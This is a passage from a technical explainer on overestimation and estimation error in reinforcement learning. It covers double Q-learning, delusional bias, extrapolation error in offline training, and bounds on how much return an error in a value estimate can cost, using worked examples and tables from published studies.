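Double DQN trains only one network, and its older copy shares many of the same errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, returned to the original design and trained two value functions, each evaluating the actions that the other selects. They tested two versions on 57 Atari games, one in which the value functions shared all but the last layer of a network and one in which they used separate networks. Both versions overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it in aggregate.

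Further separation did not keep improving performance. The separate networks mostly underestimated, and they played a few games, such as Venture and Tennis, poorly. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own half of the data, performance got worse in nearly all of the 11 games tested. Training the separate networks twice as often made the estimates in one game diverge downwards. The researchers say that their results do not establish that reducing overestimation causes better performance. Their best overall version still overestimated in many games, which suggests that stable learning can matter as much as removing the bias.

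With many actions, neither Q-learning nor double Q-learning stays close to the true value. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated a single state in which every action returns to the same state and pays a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. They used a discount factor of 0.95. Because the mean reward is 0, the true value of every action is also 0. As the number of actions grew from 20 to 80, Q-learning's highest estimate rose from 24.6 to 39.6, while double Q-learning's fell from −27.4 to −53.5.

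The negative figures are surprising because a double estimator should have no bias when all actions are equally good. Li and colleagues attribute them to a growing gap between the two tables' estimates for the same action. The way the agent collects data probably contributes. It mostly takes the action with the highest combined estimate, so estimates that happen to fall low are rarely corrected, and this introduces bias.

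Their own method uses one table's estimates to shortlist the K highest-rated actions and the other table's estimates to pick the best of these. Setting K to 1 gives double Q-learning, and setting it to the number of actions gives something close to ordinary Q-learning. The bias moves from negative to positive as K increases between these values. With 80 actions, a shortlist of six brought the final estimate to −0.6, whereas 20 actions required a shortlist of about three. These settings were easy to find because the researchers knew the correct answer was 0.

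### Delusional bias

The errors described so far come from estimates that are inexact at the moment of the update. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) identified an error with a different source. A neural network or linear function with limited capacity cannot represent every combination of greedy choices. Suppose no setting of its parameters makes "left" the greedy action at one junction and "right" the greedy action at another. Q-learning can still pass back the value of "left" from the first junction and the value of "right" from the second, because each update takes its maximum independently. The estimates for earlier states then assume a policy that the agent can never follow. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias, and they found that it can cause overestimation, underestimation, instability and divergence.

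In one of their examples, the best representable policy has a value of 0.5. As *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) retells it, Q-learning with some random exploration must end up with a compromise policy whose value is only 0.3, under a range of rewards and discount factors. More data cannot close this gap. A second estimator would not obviously help either, because the conflict is between choices in different states and would exist without noise.

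Lu and colleagues proposed storing each passed-back value with the choices it depends on, and combining only values whose choices are compatible. They proved that this removes the bias. Tracking these choices is impractical for large networks, so Su and colleagues proposed a penalty that pushes the training targets towards agreement with a single representable policy, and a search over several candidate value functions.

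### When fresh experience corrects the values

An agent that gathers its own data tends to correct overestimates by acting on them, which an agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot do. Van Hasselt points out that mostly greedy exploration helps Q-learning make these corrections because it updates overestimated actions more often than others.

Overestimation sometimes helps. Lan and colleagues gave an agent a choice between ending the run with a reward of 0 and entering a state with eight actions, whose rewards varied by up to 1 either side of a common mean. When the mean was 0.1, overestimation led Q-learning to the noisy state, and it learned the right policy fastest, while double Q-learning learned a worse one. When the mean was −0.1, every method found the right policy, but double Q-learning was fastest and Q-learning wasted time on the noisy state.

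Learning corrects an overestimate quickly when the reward follows immediately, as it would at the storeroom's shelves. It does so more slowly when the target contains the same error, as in roulette, where every bet leads back to the same inflated maximum. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a simple example. Two actions both pay 0 and return to the same state, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05. The behaviour policy takes the first action nine times in ten, and the initial estimates are −20 for the first action and 1 for the second.

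The second action has the higher estimate, so its target is 0.9 times its own estimate. Each update closes only a small part of the small gap between the estimate and its target, so the error takes about 1,400 steps to halve. The first action's underestimate of 20 is gone after about 70 steps, and by then it is becoming overestimated too, because its updates use the second action's inflated value.

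Lee proves that this asymmetry holds in general for the guaranteed rates at which errors shrink. The rate for positive errors is never faster than the rate for negative ones, and it can be slower. The result compares two upper bounds, so an individual run may not show the difference. In the example, much of the contrast arises because the agent rarely tries the overestimated action. If it took that action nine times in ten, the error would halve in about 150 steps, which is faster but still slow for an agent that acts on the estimate in the meantime. DQN also gathered its own experience throughout training, and it still overestimated in all 49 games.

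Thrun and Schwartz suggested targets that include several observed rewards before the first estimate, which leaves less of the target to bootstrapping. But even a critic trained on complete observed returns can mislead the greedy step, as Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show with an example free of both noise and bootstrapping. An agent chooses once between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth 2. Each path has two states, and the critic can store only two values for the four of them:

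| State | True value from there | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| Left path, first state | 0 | Right path, second state |
| Left path, second state | −1 | Right path, first state |
| Right path, first state | 2 | Left path, second state |
| Right path, second state | 3 | Left path, first state |

If the agent goes right, it learns the exact values 2 and 3 for the states it visits. The first state on the left then also has an estimate of 3, so the greedy step switches the agent to the left path. Experience there corrects the overestimate from 3 to 0, but it also lowers the shared estimate for the first state on the right from 2 to −1. Going left now looks better than going right, so the agent stays on the worse path permanently. Its estimates are exact for every state it visits. The remaining error is an underestimate on the right path, which persists because the agent no longer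 collects data there.

Young and Sutton found similar behaviour in small neural networks. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs settled on values that favoured the worse path, and the other seven alternated between the two paths. With four hidden units, enough to represent all the values, the networks learned the better path, but very slowly.

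## Actions the data never covered, and repeated optimisation on one dataset

An agent that learns offline, from one fixed dataset, cannot correct its overestimates by acting on them. The critic can be badly wrong about actions the data do not cover, and repeated policy improvement on the same data can fit the policy more and more closely to the critic's errors.

### Extrapolation error

A critic learns by reducing the difference between its estimates and their targets for the states and actions in the dataset. This objective doesn't measure error on any other action, so a critic can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about an action the data doesn't cover. Its estimate for that action depends on how it generalises from the data.

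A lookup table leaves the value of any action missing from the data at its starting value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values for an altered problem, in which any missing action ends the run and gives a reward equal to the starting value of its table entry. If the delivery robot's logs contain no trip to the near office and that entry starts at 2, it stays at 2. The greedy robot therefore goes to the near office and earns 0.8, although it would have earned 1.0 at the far office.

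Estimators that generalise, such as neural networks, fill the gap from similar examples. Fujimoto and colleagues give a small case in which this also fails. Suppose that pressing a button in room A pays 1 and takes the agent to room B. Waiting in B pays nothing and takes it back to A, while pressing the button in B pays nothing and leaves it there. The dataset shows only the best behaviour, which is to press in A and wait in B. The estimator values an action in any room by averaging over the recorded uses of that action, and it has one record of each. With γ = 0.9, the estimates satisfy

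Q̂(press) = 1 + 0.9 Q̂(wait) and Q̂(wait) = 0.9 Q̂(press)

The solution is 5.26 for pressing and 4.74 for waiting, which is exactly right for both records. But the estimator also gives 5.26 for pressing in room B, where the true value is at most 4.26. A greedy agent that starts in A therefore presses once, moves to B and keeps pressing there. It earns 1 in total instead of 5.26, even though the data came from an optimal policy and contained no noise.

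Fujimoto and colleagues call such unrealistic values for unseen actions extrapolation error. Missing data is the most obvious of the three causes they name. The second is that, when outcomes are random, their frequencies in a finite dataset differ from the true probabilities. The third is that training weights each action by how often it appears in the data, so the fit can be poor for an action that the behaviour policy took rarely but the new policy takes often.

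Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but they tend to vary widely, so the greedy step favours unsupported actions just as it favoured the ten poorly measured actions over the known one. Continuous action spaces contain infinitely many unsupported actions, and an actor that follows the slope of Q̂ uphill can easily leave the region the data cover.

Bootstrapping then carries the errors back to actions the data do cover. The target for a recorded action is r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)). The dataset contains the next state s′ but may not contain π(s′), the action the current policy would take there. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) trace the build-up of overestimation in offline training to these missing actions.

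### Two agents, one dataset

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents on three kinds of data that the agents had not gathered themselves, using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that trains the actor directly on Q̂.

The first dataset contained all the experience of a DDPG agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions. A new agent trained on this large and varied dataset performed poorly, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

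The second test trained two DDPG agents side by side on the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that went into it. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so neither the quality nor the amount of data can explain the difference. Only the agent that acted kept receiving data about its own choices, including those it overestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the agents' initial policies was enough to trigger the error.

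In the third test, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour. The learner only had to copy the expert, but it soon began to take actions the expert never took, its estimates diverged and it failed to learn. An expert's data contains little evidence that other actions are bad, because the expert repeats good ones.

Poor data can be more useful if they cover more of the task. DDPG learned two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour, which was enough to cover these small problems.

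Fujimoto and colleagues also tested their own algorithm, BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions close to the data, and varied how far the policy could move from the recorded actions. On the expert dataset, widening the permitted range lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. This ties the failure more directly to unsupported actions, since the data and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

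The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, which have only a few possible actions, using data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms did worse than that policy. Those that performed best also had stable value estimates.

### Errors that act as an extra reward

Extrapolation error can ruin a policy in a single improvement step. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further problem, which it calls iterative error exploitation. It arises when an agent evaluates and improves its policy several times on one dataset.

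Suppose that the agent estimates the values of a policy π, and that each estimate misses its target by an amount ε(s, a). Then

Q̂^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε(s, a) + γE[Q̂^π(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. The estimate on the right obeys the same equation, so it can be replaced by its own reward, error and next estimate. Repeating this substitution gives

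Q̂^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

The subscripts count the steps from (s, a) under π. The first sum is the true value, Q^π(s, a), and the second is the total error. The error enters the estimate exactly as a reward would, so Q̂^π is the correct value of π in a problem whose reward is r + ε.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that ε is the same for every policy. They argue that errors depend mainly on the data, and that each new critic usually starts from the previous one, which passes errors on. The effect doesn't need identical errors in every round, since strong correlation between them is enough.

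If ε is fixed, the policy improvement theorem applies to the problem with reward r + ε. Each greedy step never lowers the total of reward and error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for the reward alone. A policy can raise the total by collecting more error, mostly where the data are thin.

In the delivery robot example, one round of improvement can help and the next can do harm. As before, the behaviour policy tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over the parcel, and both shelves in the storeroom beyond the hall are worth 0. However, a few noisy records suggest that one shelf is worth 1.5. The behaviour policy chooses that shelf one time in ten.

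| First move from the lobby | True value with the best choices afterwards | Estimate for the behaviour policy | Estimate after one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near office | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Far office | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Hall | 0 | 0.11 | 1.09 |

The behaviour policy seldom chooses the overestimated shelf, so at first the error adds only 0.9³ × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.11 to the estimate for the hall. The first greedy step sends the robot to the near office, where it earns 0.8. After that step, the robot would also always hand over the parcel if it were at the far office, and always choose the overestimated shelf if it were in the storeroom. The next evaluation accounts for both changes. It raises the estimate for the far office to its true value of 1.0, but it raises the estimate for the hall to 1.09, so the second greedy step sends the robot to the storeroom for a return of 0. Without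 the error, the second step would have found the best policy.

Double Q-learning addresses a similar overestimation, but in agents that keep receiving new data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish it from the offline problem. In offline training, every round reuses the same data, and the policy can exploit the errors in that data a little more each time.

### A gridworld with many bad squares

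Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 15-by-15 grid. Every action in the top right corner gives a reward of 1. Every action along the left or bottom wall gives a random reward from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 1. The behaviour policy, which follows an optimal policy a fifth of the time and otherwise moves at random, produces 100 runs of 100 steps each. The agent is given the transition dynamics and has to estimate only the rewards, so all the error comes from noise in the rewards and ε really is the same for every policy.

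An agent that has tried an action only a few times in one of the 29 bad squares can easily get the sign of its reward wrong. The average observed reward is positive about 16 per cent of the time after four tries, and less than 1 per cent of the time after 25. If a policy's estimated reward were 0.3 on every step, its estimated value would be 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, even if it really lost 0.5 a step and had a true value of −5.

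In each round, the agent sets the new policy to

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(Q̂(s, a)/α)

where β is the behaviour policy, Q̂ holds the estimates for the previous round's policy and α is 0.1. This is the exact solution when the agent maximises Q̂ minus α times the KL divergence from β. The first improved policy turned out to be the best. In later rounds, the few overestimated squares kept their errors, and the evaluation spread those errors over more and more of the grid.

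The result reversed when Brandfonbrener and colleagues changed one part of the behaviour policy. For the fifth of the time that it had followed an optimal policy, it now moved down and left, towards the bad squares. Several rounds of improvement then did far better than one. The new data covered the bad squares well, which reduced the errors there. They also contained fewer visits to the good corner, so the reward there raised the behaviour policy's own values less far across the grid, and the agent needed more rounds to find the way to it. Since one change had both effects, the example does not show how much each contributed.

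### One improvement or many

These grids suggest that the number of useful rounds depends on the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. They compared three training schemes:

- One-step training estimates the values of the behaviour policy and improves the policy once. The targets use the next action recorded in the data, so the critic never bootstraps from an unsupported action.
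- Multi-step training repeats evaluation and improvement five times.
- Iterative training alternates small updates of the actor and the critic, as most actor-critic algorithms do.

All three used the same networks, number of policy updates and kind of penalty on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

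| Robot and data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
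| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On data from a partly trained, "medium" policy, one-step training scored 8 to 29 points higher than the better alternative. Adding expert data mostly narrowed the gap. On random data, repeated improvement roughly doubled the score for two of the three robots, but the scores stayed low.

Other teams' iterative algorithms, which included refinements that this comparison left out, had scored even higher on random data, reaching up to 35.4 on HalfCheetah. But across 16 datasets, the best of three one-step methods beat the best of these published results on ten and tied on one. Three of its five losses were on the random datasets.

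Brandfonbrener and colleagues also mixed random and medium data for HalfCheetah in different proportions. One-step training overtook the other two methods with a surprisingly small share of medium data. They attribute this to a trade-off that also appears in the robot's storeroom example. Each round of evaluation spreads errors as well as information about good rewards, so more rounds help when coverage keeps the errors small. They have no theory that predicts which effect will be larger.

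In iterative runs, performance often improved for a while and then fell sharply. A stronger penalty could prevent this, but it kept the policy so close to the behaviour policy that a new evaluation added little, and all three schemes then performed about the same. One-step training worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. The researchers chose the strength for each dataset by testing six settings in the simulator. An agent with only its dataset cannot do this, so the sensitivity of the other two schemes could hurt performance more in real use than in the table.

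### A critic trained on independent data

When an iterative critic overestimates a policy's value, the policy may have moved so far from the data that any critic would estimate its value badly, or it may have adapted to the particular errors of the critic that trained it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a second critic to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers saved policies at various points during iterative training on HalfCheetah's medium data. For each policy, they trained a new critic from scratch on a fresh dataset of 1,000 runs, collected with a close imitation of the behaviour policy. The new critic therefore had the same kind of data as the original and the same difficulty in evaluating a policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy. It differed from the original only in having played no part in producing the policy. The researchers then took 1,000 state-action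 pairs from the original dataset, ran the policy three times from each in the simulator, and compared the average returns with both critics' estimates.

The original critic overestimated, while the independent critic did not show the same bias, because the policy had not adapted to its errors. Distance from the data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since it should have made both critics overestimate to a similar degree. Distance did make evaluation harder, however, as the independent critic's squared error grew when training moved the policy further from the behaviour policy.

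The principle is the same as choosing the winner of an experiment on one half of the data and measuring its value on the other. An agent without a simulator could set aside part of its dataset for a second critic. A large gap between the two critics would be a warning, though the agent would still need some way to find the true returns to tell which critic was wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because two networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and comparing them cannot detect an error they share.

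### How hard a policy searches its critic

Even with a fixed critic, the result depends on how the agent turns the critic's estimates into a policy. The three common methods differ mainly in which actions the critic evaluates.

| Method | Actions that the critic rates | What limits the search |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted imitation | Those recorded in the data | The range of recorded actions |
| Best of M | M samples from an imitation of the behaviour policy | The number of samples |
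| Gradient ascent through Q̂ | Whatever the actor currently chooses | A penalty for leaving the data, if there is one |

Weighted imitation trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(τ(Q̂ − V̂)), where V̂ estimates the value of the state and a larger τ favours actions with high Q̂ more strongly. Best of M draws M candidate actions and takes the one with the highest Q̂. At M = 1 it imitates the data, and as M grows it approaches greedy maximisation over all the actions the behaviour policy might take. Gradient ascent adjusts the actor to raise Q̂.

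Best of M and the formula from the gridworld can respond very differently to the same error. Suppose that the behaviour policy takes one action once in 1,000 times, and that the critic overestimates its value by 1. All other actions have the same true value and correct estimates. Best of M takes the overestimated action whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1 per cent of the time for M = 10, 10 per cent for M = 100 and 63 per cent for M = 1,000. It cannot make an action more than M times as likely as before, however large the error is. The formula from the gridworld has no such limit. With α = 1, it chooses the overestimated action 0.3 per cent of the time, but with α = 0.1 it multiplies the action's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others and chooses it 96 per cent of the time.

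With unlimited data, weighted imitation leads to the same formula, with τ in place of 1/α. In practice, it uses the critic's estimates only for actions that appear in the data. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, note that weighted imitation and best-of-M selection therefore avoid a direct source of exploitation, but that the quality of the recorded actions limits what they can achieve. If the data contain only bad actions in some state, the policy can only copy bad actions there.

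These two methods do not remove the problem entirely, because the critic's errors also vary among the recorded actions. Wibault and colleagues built a two-level agent whose upper level sets short-term goals and whose lower level chooses movements to reach them. Both methods helped at the upper level, but at the lower level they performed worse than plain imitation. The researchers attribute this partly to the exploitation of errors in Q̂ and partly to the weighting, which left fewer examples with real influence on training.

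Less search is not always safer. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran the three methods on the same critics, in 16 combinations of task and critic. Gradient ascent with an imitation penalty matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of them. The table shows six of the results with critics trained by implicit Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of the best recorded actions without rating unrecorded ones. Each task is scored on its own scale.

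| Task | Weighted imitation | Best of M | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Hopper | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 14 | 20 |

Park and colleagues suggest several reasons why weighted imitation is weak. It can only produce actions within the range of the recorded ones, whereas gradient ascent can move somewhat beyond them. A few records can also dominate its training. A record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so the policy learns mainly from a small part of the data and overfits. In a maze task, gradient ascent worked best with a penalty of intermediate strength.

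These results fit with the success of one-step training. Park and colleagues trained each critic without bootstrapping from unsupported actions and finished training it before extracting a policy. The policy could exploit the critic's errors, but the critic was not trained again on targets containing those errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that gradient ascent with a penalty performed best among their three one-step methods on 9 of 12 locomotion datasets.

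Park and colleagues also compared datasets from expert policies with different amounts of random noise in their actions. Noisier data covered more states but contained worse actions, and it generally led to better policies. They found that in many tasks the policy was already about as accurate as it would get on states like those in the data, and its performance depended on how well it generalised to the new states it reached when it acted. They explain the benefit of noisier data by this need to generalise, not by extrapolation error in the critic, though wider coverage helps with both.

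*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the search for actions with high estimated value goes too far. A flow policy produces an action by starting from random noise and shifting it in small steps until it resembles the actions in the data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues trained such policies purely by imitation and used the gradient of a separately trained critic to steer the steps towards higher estimates. They tested several ways of computing this gradient on simulated manipulation tasks.

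For most versions, a higher estimated value for the finished action roughly corresponded to better performance. The exception was the simplest version, which takes the critic's gradient at the unfinished action. The critic had learned only from finished actions, so its gradient at unfinished ones was unreliable. This version reached the highest estimated values, even higher than choosing the best of several samples, but it performed poorly. Its actions were also the furthest from any in the dataset.

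This version's poor performance on the manipulation tasks more likely came from wrong value estimates, the explanation Zhou and colleagues favour, than from a poor gradient that failed to find actions the critic rated highly. In a one-dimensional example with a known value function, they show that this version ends up at the wrong action. But on the manipulation tasks it found the highest estimates, so weak optimisation cannot explain its poor performance there.

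Zhou and colleagues' own method predicts the finished action at each step and takes the gradient there. It raised estimates about as much as best-of-M selection did and performed better than selection from four samples, while using much less computation. Selection from 16 samples performed about as well. The faulty gradient still did better than theirs on the easiest of five harder, goal-directed environments. Giving the better gradient more weight relative to imitation at first improved performance steeply in most environments, but too large a weight could lower it again by pushing actions beyond those that the data supported.

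## How much performance an estimation error can cost

If an estimated value function is never wrong by more than a known amount, a greedy policy that relies on it can lose only a limited amount of return. Singh and Yee proved the standard version of this limit in 1994, slightly tightening a result Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. The limit grows as later rewards count for more, and it holds only if the error is small in every state.

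### From error to loss

Let V* and Q* be the state and action values of an optimal policy, and suppose that an estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state. The agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, so it can look one step ahead. In each state it takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. The loss of this greedy policy π in a state s is

L(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

Consider the state z where the loss is largest. Let a be an optimal action there and b the action that the greedy policy takes. Since the agent preferred b,

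r(z, a) + γE[V̂(s′) | a] ≤ r(z, b) + γE[V̂(s′) | b]

At worst, V̂ is ε too low in every state that a leads to and ε too high in every state that b leads to. Putting V* in place of V̂ therefore changes each side by at most γε, which gives

Q*(z, a) − Q*(z, b) ≤ 2γε

The left side is the cost of taking b once and acting optimally from then on. But the greedy policy may go on making mistakes, so its full loss also includes the loss in the next state:

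L(z) = Q*(z, a) − Q*(z, b) + γE[L(s′) | b]

No state has a larger loss than z, so L(z) ≤ 2γε + γL(z). Solving for L(z) gives the bound:

L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

The greedy policy can give up 2γε at every step, and 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the steps.

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities chooses by Q̂ instead. If Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, a single choice can lose up to 2ε in value, because the errors affect the comparison directly, without being discounted, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). If the agent plans with V̂ and its reward estimates are wrong by up to η, the first bound grows by 2η/(1 − γ).

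Without discounting, the losses from each step add up. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) derives a bound of 2Nε on the total loss over N steps for a controller that looks one step ahead. The paper's own controller has an error term that doesn't grow with N, but its bound also has a term with no limit known in advance, so neither method is always better.

### A small mistake at every step

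Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The first bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.01 = 19.8, and the bound for action values is 20. An error of a thousandth of the highest possible return can therefore reduce the return by about a fifth of that maximum.

A simple example reaches the second figure. A machine has two buttons. The first gives a reward of 0.2 per press and the second gives nothing. Pressing the first button forever earns 0.2/0.01 = 20. The second button has an optimal action value of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, since Q* measures the return from pressing it once and then switching to the first. If the first estimate is 0.1 too low and the second 0.1 too high, both estimates are 19.9. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of the second button presses it forever and earns nothing.

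With errors of 0.09, the estimates would be 19.91 and 19.89, and the agent would lose nothing. In general, a greedy policy is optimal if every error in Q̂ is smaller than half the smallest action gap. The worst case requires errors of about half the gap that lower the estimate for the better action and raise it for the worse one, in states the agent keeps returning to.

When actions are continuous, the loss can shrink faster than the error. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) compares how quickly the true value falls away from the best action with how quickly the estimation error changes between nearby actions. Suppose a robot arm loses d² in value when its torque is d away from the best setting, and the estimation error differs by at most 0.1d between the two settings. The greedy torque is then at most 0.1 from the best one, so that choice loses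 at most 0.01 in value. If the error were ten times smaller, this limit on the loss would be a hundred times smaller.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Singh and Yee's bound pessimistic but finite. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times the largest error, ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound exceeds it once ε passes about 0.5. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a value function that is accurate everywhere to within 1 per cent of the highest possible return.

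A policy can also fail completely at a task while losing little return. Singh and Yee warn of this for tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal. If reaching the goal on the fiftieth step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### One greedy step, then many

An agent in training usually estimates the values of its current policy, not the optimal ones. It therefore needs to know how much worse its next policy could be. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, quote a standard answer. If the estimate is within ε of V^π in every state, the greedy policy π′ satisfies

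V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) − 2γε/(1 − γ)

in every state. The proof is much the same, with the current policy's action in place of the optimal one. When ε is zero, this is the policy improvement theorem.

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, which turns a return into an average reward per step. On their scale, the example's error of 0.1 becomes 0.001, and its bound of 19.8 out of 100 becomes 0.198 out of 1. The formula stays the same because the error and the loss shrink by the same factor. An error of 0.1 on their scale would be a hundred times as large as the error in the example.

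Approximate policy iteration repeats this step, with a new error of up to ε in each round. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the bound on its loss in the long run:

2γε/(1 − γ)²

The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the repetition. With exact values, each round multiplies the largest remaining loss by γ or less. Errors can add up to 2γε/(1 − γ) back, so

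Lₖ₊₁ ≤ γLₖ + 2γε/(1 − γ)

where Lₖ is the largest loss after k rounds. In the example, a round removes at least 1 per cent of the loss and may add 19.8. These balance at 1,980. As no policy can lose more than 100, the bound says nothing at all.

The table shows how both bounds change with the discount factor, for ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Bound when V̂ is within ε of V* | Long-run bound for policy iteration |
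|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 1,980 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 199.8 | 199,800 |

At γ = 0.99, the long-run bound drops below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.005.

There is a problem in which policy iteration reaches this bound, and Scherrer and Lesner show that value iteration, which updates the estimates directly as Q-learning does, reaches it too. They note that researchers commonly consider the bound too conservative for practical use. In this problem, the states form a numbered chain. From any state above the first, the agent can move down one state without a penalty or stay and incur one. The best policy always moves and has a return of 0. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.198 in state 2 and 0.394 in state 3, and it approaches 19.8 far up the chain.

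Each round of value iteration adds an error of −0.1 to one state's estimate and +0.1 to the next state's. These errors add to those from earlier rounds, so an accumulated error d becomes γ(d + ε) after each round, as in Thrun and Schwartz's path to a goal. Eventually the estimates for two neighbouring states are wrong by nearly 10 in opposite directions, and staying in the upper state looks as good as moving. A policy that stays there loses almost 19.8 at every step, or nearly 1,980 in total.

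The chain proves that no tighter formula holds for problems in general. But the chain's penalties are far larger than any reward in the worked example, where the range of rewards limits the loss to 100.

The chain also shows why the bound is so large, since a policy that makes a single wrong choice repeats it forever. Scherrer and Lesner consider an agent that cycles through the last m policies instead of always using the newest. In the chain, this agent incurs the penalty once, and then an older policy moves it out of that state. The general bound falls to 2γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)], which is about 207 for ten policies and 31 for a hundred, and approaches 19.8 as m grows.

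### Errors on average and errors everywhere

All these bounds require a limit on the error in every state. Training doesn't provide one, because it reduces an average error over the data. Suppose the storeroom accounts for one in 1,000 of the delivery robot's records and its value is overestimated by 1.5. If all other estimates are still exact, the average error over the data is 0.0015. But a greedy robot that always heads for the storeroom is affected by the full error of 1.5 on every run.

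The loss depends on which states the greedy policy visits, so a guarantee based on average error must account for how much the distribution of those states differs from that of the data.

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) does this with concentrability coefficients. Such a coefficient divides the chance that some sequence of policies reaches a state after a given number of steps by that state's share of the training data. In the robot's case it is at least 1,000, because the robot can reach the storeroom with certainty. If a policy can reach a state that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound. For ordinary approximate policy iteration, the coefficients cover every sequence of policies. Conservative policy iteration, which changes the policy only partly in each round, has a guarantee that depends only on the states an optimal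 policy visits.

Even the largest error, ε, is hard to measure, because computing it requires the true values. Singh and Yee point out that an agent can instead find the largest change, δ, that one exact update would make to V̂. Then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), so the greedy policy loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is again 1,980.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) examines the same problem for the values of a fixed policy. The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and its expected target, which is calculated from the next estimate. If the largest Bellman error is C, the largest value error is between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). For C = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that range is about 0.05 to 10.

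The upper limit occurs when every estimate is 10 too high. Each estimate then differs from its target by only 0.1, because the target is also 9.9 too high. But a uniform error doesn't change the greedy policy, so a value error of 10 can leave performance unaffected.

### One large overestimate is enough

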